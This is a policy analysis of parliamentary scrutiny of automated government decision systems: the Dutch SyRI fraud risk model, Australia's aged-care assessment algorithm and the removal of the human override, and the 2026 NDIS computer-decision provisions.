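WISeR began without a vote in Congress, but the Dutch parliament passed a law for System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI linked data held by many public bodies to flag people, companies and addresses for possible benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Parliament adopted the law in 2013 without a debate or a roll call, and the government set the details by decree in 2014. Neither the law nor the decree contained the risk model. In February 2020 a court declared the rules invalid, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system chose whom to flag.

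### A practice that came before the law

Officials had been linking files for years. In 2003 the tax authority, benefit agencies, municipalities and inspectors agreed to run joint "intervention teams" against fraud. In a project that started in 2005, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection regulator criticised the project, government investigators moved the linking into a closed environment they called the "black box". The teams ran 160 projects between 2008 and 2014, and 22 of them used SyRI or a forerunner.

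The parliamentary inquiry that examined the childcare benefits risk model also questioned the civil servant who had led the work on the SyRI bill. According to the hearing transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), she testified that the regulator had let the minister continue on condition that he eventually put the system into legislation. Municipalities were also asking for wider powers to link files. She said the need for a new law was settled from the start.

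There was little evidence that linking data worked. In June 2012 an inspectorate reported that linking had uncovered some fraud, but that municipalities had shared too little information about the results to show how effective it was. The ministry did no further research. It relied on figures from earlier projects and wrote a duty to report results into the law.

### From a request to a risk report

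The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that struck down the rules, describes the procedure:

1. Two or more agencies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, formed an alliance for a project, usually aimed at one neighbourhood.
2. They sent a request to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment, stating the purpose, the data, the indicators and the risk model. Each agency judged for itself whether it needed to share its data.
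3. A steering group, made up mostly of bodies that fight fraud, advised the minister. If the minister agreed, he announced the start date in the Government Gazette.
4. The agencies sent their files to a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau, which replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and ran the risk model on the combined data.
5. The model gave points for each indicator, with more points for less common ones. If a total reached a preset cut-off, the foundation restored the identity behind the code and passed the case to the ministry.
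6. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate set aside chance matches and issued a risk report on each remaining case.
7. The agencies decided whether to investigate. The report stayed in a register for up to two years.

An agency could not penalize someone based only on a risk report. But the government did not tell people when it had issued a report on them. They could ask whether they were in the register, though officials could refuse to answer during an investigation.

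The decree allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, education funding, fines, permits, civic integration duties and whether a person had health insurance. The housing category covered address records, rent, and water and energy use.

| Choice | Where it sat | What an outsider could read |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and main agencies | The Act | The full text |
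| Categories of data | The decree | The full text |
| Neighbourhood and data for one project | The agencies' request | A notice of the project |
| Indicators, points and cut-off | The risk model | A few examples |

The decree defined a risk model as a set of predetermined indicators, and a separate one-sentence provision required the minister to adopt one or more models. The indicators the government published as examples included benefit claimants who register at different addresses but live together, and a sharp rise in someone's bank balance.

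Suppose the first indicator scores five points, the second scores four, and the cut-off is seven. The system then flags only people who match both. If an analyst lowers the cut-off to five, the first indicator is enough, and every couple whose records suggest a shared home is referred to the inspectorate. The analyst could make that change without amending the Act or the decree.

### What the Council of State objected to

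The Netherlands has no parliamentary committee that checks every instrument against fixed principles, but the Council of State does similar work from outside parliament, advising on bills and draft decrees before the government finishes them. The Tweede Kamer's *Advies Raad van State en nader rapport* (2013) contains the Council's advice of 14 December 2012 on the SyRI bill and the minister's reply.

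The Council found the stated purpose broad and vague. The purpose covered whole fields of policy, such as social security and tax, as well as "related abuses", which could mean almost anything. The Council wanted a precise description, perhaps a list of the legal duties concerned. It also objected that ministers could add agencies by a simple regulation, and that important safeguards appeared only in the explanatory memorandum.

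Its most far-sighted objection was to the phrase "increased risk", the test for reporting someone. A person can show two signs that raise the chance of fraud and still be very unlikely to have committed it. For example, if one claimant in 100 commits fraud and a set of indicators triples that chance, 97 of every 100 people flagged are innocent.

The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, deleted "related abuses" and narrowed the purpose somewhat. He kept the phrase "increased risk" but added examples to the explanatory notes. He refused to require a decree for adding agencies because a decree might take too long. Much of the Council's influence was therefore on explanatory material, which is also where most of the promises that the Australian Senate's scrutiny committee obtains end up.

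### Written questions, but no debate

Members of the lower house did examine the bill in writing. The governing parties, the conservative-liberal VVD and the Labour Party, sent questions, as did the opposition Socialist Party and Christian Democrats. The government replied on 17 June 2013 in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2013).

The VVD mostly wanted the system to work well. Its members asked why agencies could decline to take part and did not have to act on every risk report. The VVD and the Christian Democrats also asked which other bodies might join, a concern the Council had raised. Three parties asked when the minister would refuse a request. In the exchange on risk analysis, nobody asked what the indicators and cut-off were or how many innocent people the system might flag.

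The Socialists asked about utility data and learned the results of a 2012 pilot in the province of Gelderland, in which officials had compared water use in about 15,000 cases. The inspectorate passed 91 signals of possible fraud to municipalities. Of these, 81 were already known frauds or had an ordinary explanation, such as a stay in an institution. Five were new frauds, and five were still under investigation. If all five open cases had proved to be fraud, officials would have found about one new fraud per 1,500 cases. The government said it would use the results to improve SyRI's indicators.

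This answer gave members a reason to ask for evidence about the system as a whole. Parliament passed the bill anyway, and it became law on 9 October 2013. A debate would have let a member press the minister on the Council's objection to "increased risk", which he had answered only with examples. That holds even if, as a defender could argue, the written stage provided the scrutiny and members saw nothing left to argue about.

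### The decree, and a correction that came late

In February 2014, the data protection regulator advised the government not to submit the draft decree in its current form. It wanted officials to select the data they needed before collecting any. In the explanatory note to Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014), the government accepted the principle but left the selection to the agencies in each project, because every project would differ.

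In its May advice on the decree, the Council of State said it could hardly think of any personal data that the 17 categories left out, and that the list seemed designed to give officials as much room as possible. It also asked how the government would apply the principle of selecting data before collecting it when drawing up the risk models. The minister tightened some descriptions but kept the broad list, and refused to exclude data older than a certain age because a project might need someone's history.

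The Council also noticed a contradiction. While the bill was being passed, the government had told parliament that SyRI could not use "special" personal data, a legal class that includes criminal records. The minister now wrote that this was "not entirely correct", since agencies could supply criminal data they had lawfully obtained from the police or the justice system. His admission appeared in Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (2014) on 22 September, ten days after the decree took effect. The decree had not needed a vote in parliament.

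### What SyRI found

Agencies started five SyRI projects after the rules took effect. Two covered neighbourhoods in Rotterdam, one covered part of Capelle aan den IJssel, one covered part of Haarlem, and the fifth was called G.A.L.O.P. II. The state confirmed in court that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts.

The government published no total for the frauds these projects uncovered. The organisations that sued the state argued that the projects had produced nothing useful, and the judgment contains no figures from the state to contradict them. The bill's explanatory memorandum had put the proceeds of all intervention projects completed in 2010 at more than €23 million, but most of those projects did not use SyRI.

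The rules required agencies to report their results to the minister within 20 months of a project's start, so that analysts could improve the model. Parliament would have waited six years for an official evaluation of whether the system worked, which was due in 2020 as part of a review of the whole Act.

### The judgment of February 2020

Civil-liberties organisations, a national council representing benefit claimants and two writers sued the state in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a pressing social need and a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

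The Hague District Court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, that the scale of benefit fraud created a pressing need, and that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective. It did not decide whether the legal basis was clear enough, because the rules failed to strike a fair balance.

The main reason was the lack of transparency. The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the judges, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts. They accepted for the time being that it did not use self-learning software, partly based on what ministers had told the lower house, whose members could not check this either.

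Secrecy also prevented the court from ruling out discrimination. Because the system combined so much data and was used only in poor districts, it might link a low income or a migration background to fraud. The court found that neither the rules nor the human check at the inspectorate gave enough assurance against such links, though it did not find that the system had made any.

The court also objected to the wide range of data and the lack of an independent check. Each agency assessed only its own files, and nobody independent judged the combined intrusion on privacy before a project began. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members had an interest in catching fraud.

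The court stopped SyRI by declaring that the section of the Act that created it, and the related chapter of the decree, had no binding effect. It left in place the section that lets agencies share data with each other. It also refused to order the state to publish its risk models, because the claimants could seek them through another legal procedure, so the ruling did not reveal how SyRI had scored people.

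The state's argument for secrecy has some force. A person who knows that the model gives points for owning several lock-up garages can register them in someone else's name. But instead of full publication, the court required either insight into the model or other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it. Parliament could have provided such a safeguard in 2013 by requiring an independent expert to test each model, or by letting a committee read it in confidence.

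On the day of the ruling, Kathalijne Buitenweg of the green party GroenLinks asked in the Tweede Kamer for a letter from the minister and a debate.

### The law on data partnerships

The Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which the lower house passed in December 2020, took much longer to get through parliament than the SyRI law. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it regulates four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets and people with complex care and safety problems. The act did not revive SyRI, but it raised the same question of how far agencies may pool data and search it with algorithms.

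The Senate spent three and a half years on the bill. It asked the Council of State for a further opinion, which arrived in November 2021, and held several rounds of written questions before debating the bill on 11 June 2024. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), speakers raised transparency, the training of the officials involved and the need for a legal check in advance. The Senate approved the bill a week later, and the Act took effect on 1 March 2025.

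The long passage through parliament produced stricter rules than SyRI's. People receive a notice when partnerships exchange their data, with some exceptions. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the justice minister had to persuade doubtful senators that the exceptions would not become the norm. An amendment in Staatsblad (2024) also narrowed one of the government's powers to make rules by decree. The government may now use that power only if it cannot wait for an Act, and it must then send parliament a bill on the same subject as soon as possible. Either chamber can reject the bill. If the SyRI Act had contained this condition, members would have voted on the 17 categories of data.

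Parliament's scrutiny of the risk models is weaker. When a member of the lower house asked how the new partnerships' algorithms differed from SyRI, the minister answered that SyRI had used risk models nobody could test and had not informed the people concerned. That answer implies that outsiders should be able to test the new models, and members can hold the government to it. But neither the notices nor the limit on decrees requires a partnership to show parliament its indicators or cut-off scores, so a member who wants to see them still has to ask the minister.

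FNV and the claimants' council, which had both taken part in the SyRI case, still feared another benefits scandal. So did New Social Contract, the party founded by Pieter Omtzigt. Its spokesman cited the data protection regulator's warning about large-scale surveillance and promised to watch how the Act affected people in practice. On the day the Senate passed the Act, it rejected a motion to promote measures and training against discrimination in the partnerships.

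## Australian aged care: a rule that removed the human override

The SyRI decree named the data that Dutch officials could combine, but not the scores that led them to flag someone. The Australian government disclosed more in September 2025, when it wrote the scores for home-care funding into an instrument that either chamber of Parliament could cancel. Since 1 November 2025, the assessor who interviews an older person has had no power to correct the funding level the software assigns, even if the assessor is sure it is wrong. This change later caused the most anger, but it was harder to see in the text than the scores were.

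### From answers to a funding class

Support at Home is the national programme that pays for nursing, cleaning, personal care and similar help for older people living at home. Applicants must be assessed by staff of organisations that hold five-year government contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Assessors record the person's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests to use as needed. One algorithm then assigns a funding class, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for a place. The department says this process is rule-based and not artificial intelligence, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025).

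The algorithm needs three results to choose a class:

1. A functional independence score from 0 to 48. A higher score means the person can do more for themselves.
2. A needs met score from 0 to 36. A higher score means existing help already covers more of the person's needs.
3. Whether the person has "significant compounding factors", based on questions about memory and medication, social life, bladder and bowel control, the person's carer, psychological health, and physical health and frailty.

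The Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) combine these results. Class 8 is for people with the greatest needs. People who do not reach class 1 go to the Commonwealth Home Support Programme (CHSP), which offers more basic help.

| Functional independence | Needs met | Class without significant compounding factors | Class with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | Any | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
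| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

Anyone who reads the table can find things to dispute. A person who scores 42 or more for independence gets only the basic programme, however serious their compounding factors are. At lower scores, those factors raise a person by one class at most, while a one-point difference in independence can move a person by three. For example, a woman with a needs met score of 20 and no significant compounding factors is in class 4 if her independence score is 25 and class 7 if it is 24.

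The table does not show the regression equations that the software uses to decide whether compounding factors are significant. These equations weigh each factor according to patterns in past data. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that they "are not specified in the Rules". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released the email under freedom-of-information law in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The equations decide between two neighbouring classes for everyone outside the top two rows, so members of Parliament received only part of the formula.

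In *Senate Speech*, delivered in March 2026, the Liberal senator Paul Scarr quoted a Guardian Australia report about a woman of 77 who cares for her 83-year-old husband, who is practically immobile and in constant back pain. After his assessment he received no home support. She said the assessor was surprised and disappointed. Scarr also described a person with motor neurone disease who asked for more help and got a result that gave them less. Neither account includes the person's scores, so an outsider cannot tell whether the recorded answers, the table or the equations produced the result.

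### A ban that the Rules do not mention

The Aged Care Act 2024 requires assessment delegates, the officials who approve a person's class, to follow criteria set out in rules. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, made those rules on 23 September 2025. Section 81-10 of the rules lists the criteria in a table and does not mention an override.

The department inferred the ban on overrides from the section's lack of any provision for them. Each combination of results fits exactly one class, so a delegate who approves class 4 for someone whose results fit class 3 is not applying the criteria. This reading of the text is sound, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the result. But a member of Parliament could have spotted the change only by comparing the Rules with what assessors were doing at the time. Guidance issued in May 2025 explicitly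 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare, and the tool had buttons for overriding them.

The department told assessors about the change on 31 October, the day before the programme started. A new edition of the assessment manual limited overrides to short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and to places in residential homes. Assessors were not to use an override to move someone from, say, class 3 to class 4.

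The released documents include talking points for calls to the assessment organisations. Officials were to say that the manual now "clarified" when assessors could override the tool, and that the update followed clear legal guidance. A list of expected questions was blunter, with one beginning "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The software kept the override function, which prompted assessors for a reason. Officials planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations as part of managing their contracts. The software therefore did not enforce the ban, which depended on section 81-10 and a staff manual.

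The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials later told a Senate hearing the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the decision came about a year before the department issued guidance that still allowed overrides. Parliament passed the Act in between, in November 2024.

### Who read the Rules

The government tabled the Rules in the House of Representatives on 7 October 2025 and in the Senate on 27 October, five days before they began to apply. The Rules are 666 pages long and their explanatory statement is 729, according to the Australian Government's legislation register. The government also issued a supplementary explanatory statement. The aged-care commentator Kathy Eager had objected to the drafts in May, when they already exceeded 700 pages. The Parliamentary Library's *Aged Care and Other Legislation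 Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) quotes her complaint that Parliament had no oversight of the process and that almost nobody could absorb so much text.

The Senate's delegated legislation committee received the Rules. Scarr, a member of the committee, told the Senate that there had been "no suggestion" of guidelines preventing assessors from overruling the tool, and he mentioned no query from the committee about section 81-10. This is a senator's recollection in a speech criticising the government. A lack of queries would be unsurprising, though, because the committee usually worries about officials having too much discretion, and this table leaves them almost none. The committee's principles also cover independent review, so it could have asked what a review would achieve if the reviewer had to apply the same table.

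Parliament had arranged another check in section 602(12) of the Act, which requires a different Senate committee to start reviewing certain rules within three months of tabling. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Aged Care* (2025) announced the review on 24 November 2025. Its list of provisions includes the code of conduct, the quality standards, restrictive practices such as restraint, and the whole chapter on funding, but leaves out section 81, on funding classes, and section 87, on priority. The committee could therefore examine how the government pays for care, but not how the software determines who gets it. It also refused submissions about personal experiences and directed people who had them to two separate inquiries into home care.

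Disallowance remained available. In its memorandum on another rule-making power in the same reforms, the government argued that disallowance ensured appropriate parliamentary scrutiny of the minister's instruments. But a vote to disallow can only remove words. If the Senate had struck out section 81-10, the programme would have had no criteria for its classes, and assessors would still have had no express power to override anything. Adding that power would have taken an Act or an amendment by the minister. By the time Scarr spoke, four and a half months after the tabling, the 15 sitting days for starting a disallowance motion had probably passed.

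### What senators learned in 2026

Members began asking about the override after constituents and clinicians complained. On 9 February 2026, the independent member Monique Ryan asked Rae in the House whether the reforms were just "robo aged care". The minister answered that assessors still had a role, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026).

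Officials explained that role more clearly at a Senate hearing. The independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that they checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said. Senators also learned that around 24% of assessments took place by telephone, and that the algorithm ignores whatever assessors write in the free-text boxes. The officials defended the boxes as useful for writing the person's support plan, which is written after the software has set the funding.

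Officials could not tell the hearing how often delegates had challenged a result, but they had figures on formal requests for review, which a person must make in writing within 28 days. The department had received about 800 since 1 November and finished 181, changing the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home-support division, told an estimates hearing that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since November and that only 0.5% of people had asked for a review. That is about 1,060 people.

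The department treated the low rate of review requests as reassuring, while the opposition stressed their growth. The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* reports that requests rose nearly sixfold in a single year. The rise does not prove that the tool made worse decisions than people had, because the government had replaced the Act, the programme and the classes at the same time. The low rate isn't good evidence of accuracy either, because many applicants are ill, and people who have just heard that nobody may change the result have little reason to request a review. A review can correct a wrongly recorded answer, but on the department's reading of the law it cannot give a higher class to someone whose answers were right, because the reviewer must follow the same table.

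At the same estimates hearing, Pugh disclosed that the government would spend $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms. Health minister Mark Butler then announced a three-month review in June. Egan (2026) reports in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that the review would not consider whether to let assessors overrule the tool. That month the department also introduced a way to correct assessment errors and an escalation pathway for difficult cases. HelloCare (2026) called this a modest administrative fix.

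The opposition, the Greens and Pocock put forward a bill together. As Aged Care Insite describes it, the bill would do three things:

- let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority
- require more transparency in the notices that tell people the decision
- allow backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025

The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 against the votes of the governing Labor party, which has no majority there. Shortly before the vote, the government promised human intervention in "outlier" cases. Rae said the government would devise its own solution, and the opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee a human review (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Labor controls the House of Representatives, and the bill has gone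 no further. Petition organisers accuse the government of blocking it there (*End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*).

### Is consistency a good enough reason?

The department's main argument is that human discretion had made the old system unfair. Pugh told senators that people with similar clinical needs often received very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the home-care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the top of the old scale, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also cited $4 billion that people in the old programme had not spent as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

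The regional gap is the best evidence for the department. Populations differ, but one region is unlikely to have more than twice another's share of very frail applicants. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people also leave money unspent when they cannot find a carer to hire. The department adds that funding is limited, so a generous assessor in one town lengthens the wait elsewhere. The Senate's bill gives that worry some support, because it would let assessors correct results only when the tool had underestimated someone's needs, and frequent corrections would raise average funding.

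A fixed formula guarantees that two people with the same recorded answers get the same class, but people still decide what to record, and two assessors may record different answers for the same person. A single point can change the result by three classes, so differences between assessors may persist in the questionnaire answers, where they are harder to notice. Pugh himself said that the tool was only as strong as the information entered into it.

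The formula can also be consistently wrong. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine wrote to ministers on 1 April 2026 that the tool did not adequately capture frailty, which the society called the leading predictor of hospital admission and death among older Australians. The table partly supports this, since the questions headed "frailty" count only as compounding factors and can add no more than one class. The consultant Lynda Henderson, a member of the tool's design working group, does not object to the questions. She blamed an "absolutely ridiculously simplistic scoring algorithm" in remarks to the Guardian that Scarr read to the Senate, and called the ban on overrides the government's worst decision.

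Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* raises another technical objection, that errors in the 11 tests compound when assessors combine them. If each test were right for 95% of people and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57%. The true effect is probably smaller, because real errors may cancel out and assessors seldom need every test. Compounding is still a reason to check the final class against what later happened to people, as well as validating each test separately.

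The department points to its testing. In 2023 it ran a three-month trial that collected 22,002 assessments, and it used more than 200,000 further assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system. In its review, which is among the released documents, Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised running such a system for a period without letting it directly affect funding, and said that whether the software could replace the human decision-maker was outside the review's scope. It also found that fewer than 3% of participants had completed the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not need them. Incontinence and psychological health are among the compounding factors, so the trial had the least data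 on some of the inputs to the unpublished equations.

According to the Nationals, officials also confirmed at an estimates hearing that the version of the tool now in use had no live trial before launch. This fits the Ombudsman's later observation that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The published evidence supports limiting assessors' discretion but doesn't justify abolishing it. The department could have kept the override and monitored its use. The software already asked for a reason each time, so managers could have used those records to investigate regions with unusually high override rates and to identify the kinds of patient the formula served badly. The department lost that information when it forbade overrides.

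### The Ombudsman and the Senate's interim report

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026 and published the findings on 26 October. In 2017 the same office had accepted a department's assurances about Robodebt, but this time it found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the main conclusions, that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results and that the department had failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. The first was that people should be able to have a decision reviewed, read a plain-language account of it and see the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was that the government should make a body responsible for checking how agencies automate decisions.

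The Ombudsman concluded that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, in the email about the missing equations, the department's official had written that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the formula was simple enough to check but outsiders had no way to do so. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the Ombudsman's report and more than 11 months after the ban took effect. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

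The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were right or estimate how many people had received a wrong one, so the finding of unreasonable administration is about explanation, review and authority. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

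A month later, a Senate committee reached a similar view. Its interim report recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and for avoidable admissions to hospitals and residential homes. That goes further than the Ombudsman did. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) also criticised the tool, but listed it alongside long waits, higher prices and the fees that older people pay towards their care. Cause is difficult to establish here because any of these could put someone in hospital sooner.

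The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the software sets funding classes and priorities, and plans to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The value of the new route will depend partly on where the government sets it out. If the minister amends section 81-10, the Senate will receive the text and can object to later changes. If the route exists only in the assessment manual, the department can narrow it overnight, as it did with the override on 31 October 2025.

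## Australian disability insurance: a statute that lets computers decide

In aged care, officials inferred the ban on overrides from what the minister's rules left out. Parliament dealt with automation more openly in disability support. In August 2026 it passed an Act that lets computer programs make certain decisions, including some that call for judgement, and lets the minister add others later.

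The Act amends the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for care, equipment and other help for people with permanent and significant disability. Each participant has a plan with a budget. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The agency that runs the scheme processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, and it already used software for many of them before the Act.

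### Why a program may need permission to decide

An Act usually gives the power to make a decision to an office holder, such as a minister or tax commissioner, who can delegate it to staff. A computer-delegation provision treats a program's result as the official's own decision. Government lawyers want these provisions because it is unclear whether a program's output counts as a "decision".

The leading case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official entered details into a template, and the software produced a letter accepting about $839,000 as full settlement of Pintarich's debt. Pintarich paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake, that the official had never decided to waive the interest, and that Pintarich still owed it. Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed, holding that a decision needs a mental process that reaches a conclusion, as well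 as an outward sign such as a letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that machines increasingly do what officials once did and that the legal meaning of a decision has to change with them.

The ruling freed the tax office from a letter that favoured the taxpayer, but the same reasoning could also hurt an agency. If a program refuses a payment and no official has thought about the case, there may be no refusal in law, and the person may have nothing to appeal. Treating the program's action as the official's removes that doubt for both sides.

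By 2024, the Australian government had counted 46 provisions in Acts that let computers make decisions. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) is a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. It criticizes Parliament for adding these provisions one at a time, many with no safeguards, and calls for the government to audit all 46.

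### What the Senate's scrutiny committees ask

Two Senate committees examine these provisions. The Scrutiny of Bills Committee reads proposed Acts, and the delegated legislation committee reads instruments. When either finds that a computer will make decisions, it asks much the same questions:

- Does the program only check facts, or does it also exercise a discretion?
- If it exercises a discretion, does automation fetter it?
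- What safeguards protect the people affected?
- If the permission is in an instrument, why did the government not put it in the Act?

Brennan and colleagues contrast two benefits. One goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a database, so a program can check who qualifies. The other goes to citizens at risk of poverty, so somebody has to judge how likely each applicant is to become poor.

Administrative law forbids officials to fetter their discretion by following a rigid rule instead of considering the individual case. The New South Wales Ombudsman concluded in 2021 that if an automated system leaves an official with no genuine discretion, it conflicts with the Act that granted the discretion and its results are unlawful. Parliament's human rights committee has also objected to provisions that automate discretionary decisions.

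In 2024 the delegated legislation committee questioned migration and biosecurity instruments on these grounds. None was disallowed on the committee's motion, since it withdrew all its protective notices that year. The committee has limited influence over such instruments because Parliament has often already agreed, in the Act, that a computer may decide. Since 2001, for example, migration law has let the minister arrange for programs to make decisions. The committee can still question the details and safeguards of instruments made under such an Act.

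### Section 59B: programs that exercise judgement

The NDIS Act now has several sections on automation. Section 59B allows the agency's chief executive to arrange for programs to take "administrative action", which covers making all or part of a decision, or refusing to make one. The term expressly includes actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules. The Act calls these evaluative determinations.

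The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's official explanation of the bill, sets out how a program comes to make such a decision:

1. The Act or an instrument made by the minister names the section under which the program may act.
2. The chief executive authorises the program in writing. This document stays inside the agency.
3. For each evaluative determination, the chief executive writes a "standard operating procedure instrument". It lists circumstances that a program can identify objectively, and the outcome that must always follow from each.
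4. The agency publishes the draft on its website seven days before the chief executive makes it. The final version goes on the public register of legislation.
5. The program decides the cases that fit the listed circumstances and sends the rest to a person.

For example, the chief executive could instruct the program to approve a claim for equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's plan. A claim for something more expensive would go to an official.

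Brennan and colleagues call the automation of discretion the most radical part of the bill and say that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had explicitly authorised it before. The main novelty is the explicit wording. The 2001 migration provision also covers decisions that involve judgement, but it does not mention discretion or require anyone to write down how the program should exercise it.

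The government answers that a program will never exercise a true discretion, because the chief executive must first reduce the easy cases to objective tests. Citron warned about this change from a standard to a rule, but here the agency has to publish the rule, which is a real improvement on a threshold in a settings file. The rule still applies in the same way to everyone who meets the listed circumstances, including a person whose situation is unusual in a way the list omits. The program would send that person's claim to an official only if the procedure required it.

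The safeguards are also weaker than they look, because a decision remains valid even if the chief executive breaches them. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what an official could lawfully do, and must tell people that a computer made the decision if the law already entitles them to a notice. The government argues that doubts about validity could disrupt thousands of payments a day, and that people can still go to court. The concern about disruption is fair for payments that the agency has approved, but less persuasive for refusals, where the person would gain from showing that the agency had ignored its duties.

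### Who can correct the computer

Section 59B also lets the chief executive replace a program's decision that is "not correct or preferable", and backdate the new decision to the day of the old one. The disability scheme therefore has a human override, which assessors in aged care lack. But the chief executive cannot delegate the power, and Brennan and colleagues point out that nobody can compel the chief executive to consider a request. They predict delays because every request must go through one office.

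The volume of claims supports them. If programs decided only half of the 660,000 daily claims and got one in a thousand wrong, they would make 330 mistakes a day, or about 120,000 a year. One executive could replace whole batches of decisions after a known software fault, but could not review that many cases individually.

The government replies that keeping the power at the top ensures accountability, and that the power adds to the ordinary routes for complaint and review. People keep any existing right to a merits review, in which another official or a tribunal reconsiders the decision afresh. Brennan and colleagues feared that the bill would undermine internal review, because the Act stops officials from reviewing decisions they were involved in, and every automated decision legally counts as the chief executive's. Section 59B(6) largely resolves this problem by allowing the chief executive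 to review such decisions. However, where the Act gives no right of review, the Act of 2026 does not create one, so the person depends on a complaint or on the chief executive choosing to step in.

Brennan and colleagues proposed letting ordinary staff replace a program's decision, as long as the new decision was no less accurate. They also suggested that programs should exercise discretion only where this clearly benefits the person. Programs could still have approved cheap equipment quickly, but an official would have considered any refusal that involved judgement. The government adopted neither proposal.

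### Section 59C: what the minister can add

Section 59C lists four sections of the NDIS Act under which programs may act. Three concern claims and maximum prices. The fourth concerns the contents of existing plans, where the agency wants to use software to sort kinds of support into groups. The government says it listed only provisions for which the whole process was clear. For instance, a program can easily reject a claim that would exceed the total in a person's plan, because the test is arithmetic.

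The minister can then extend the list by instrument to any other provision of the Act or the rules made under it. If the provision involves an evaluative determination, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is appropriate. The Parliament of Australia memorandum mentions, as possible additions, whether an applicant meets the age and residence requirements and how the agency sets budgets under a new planning system.

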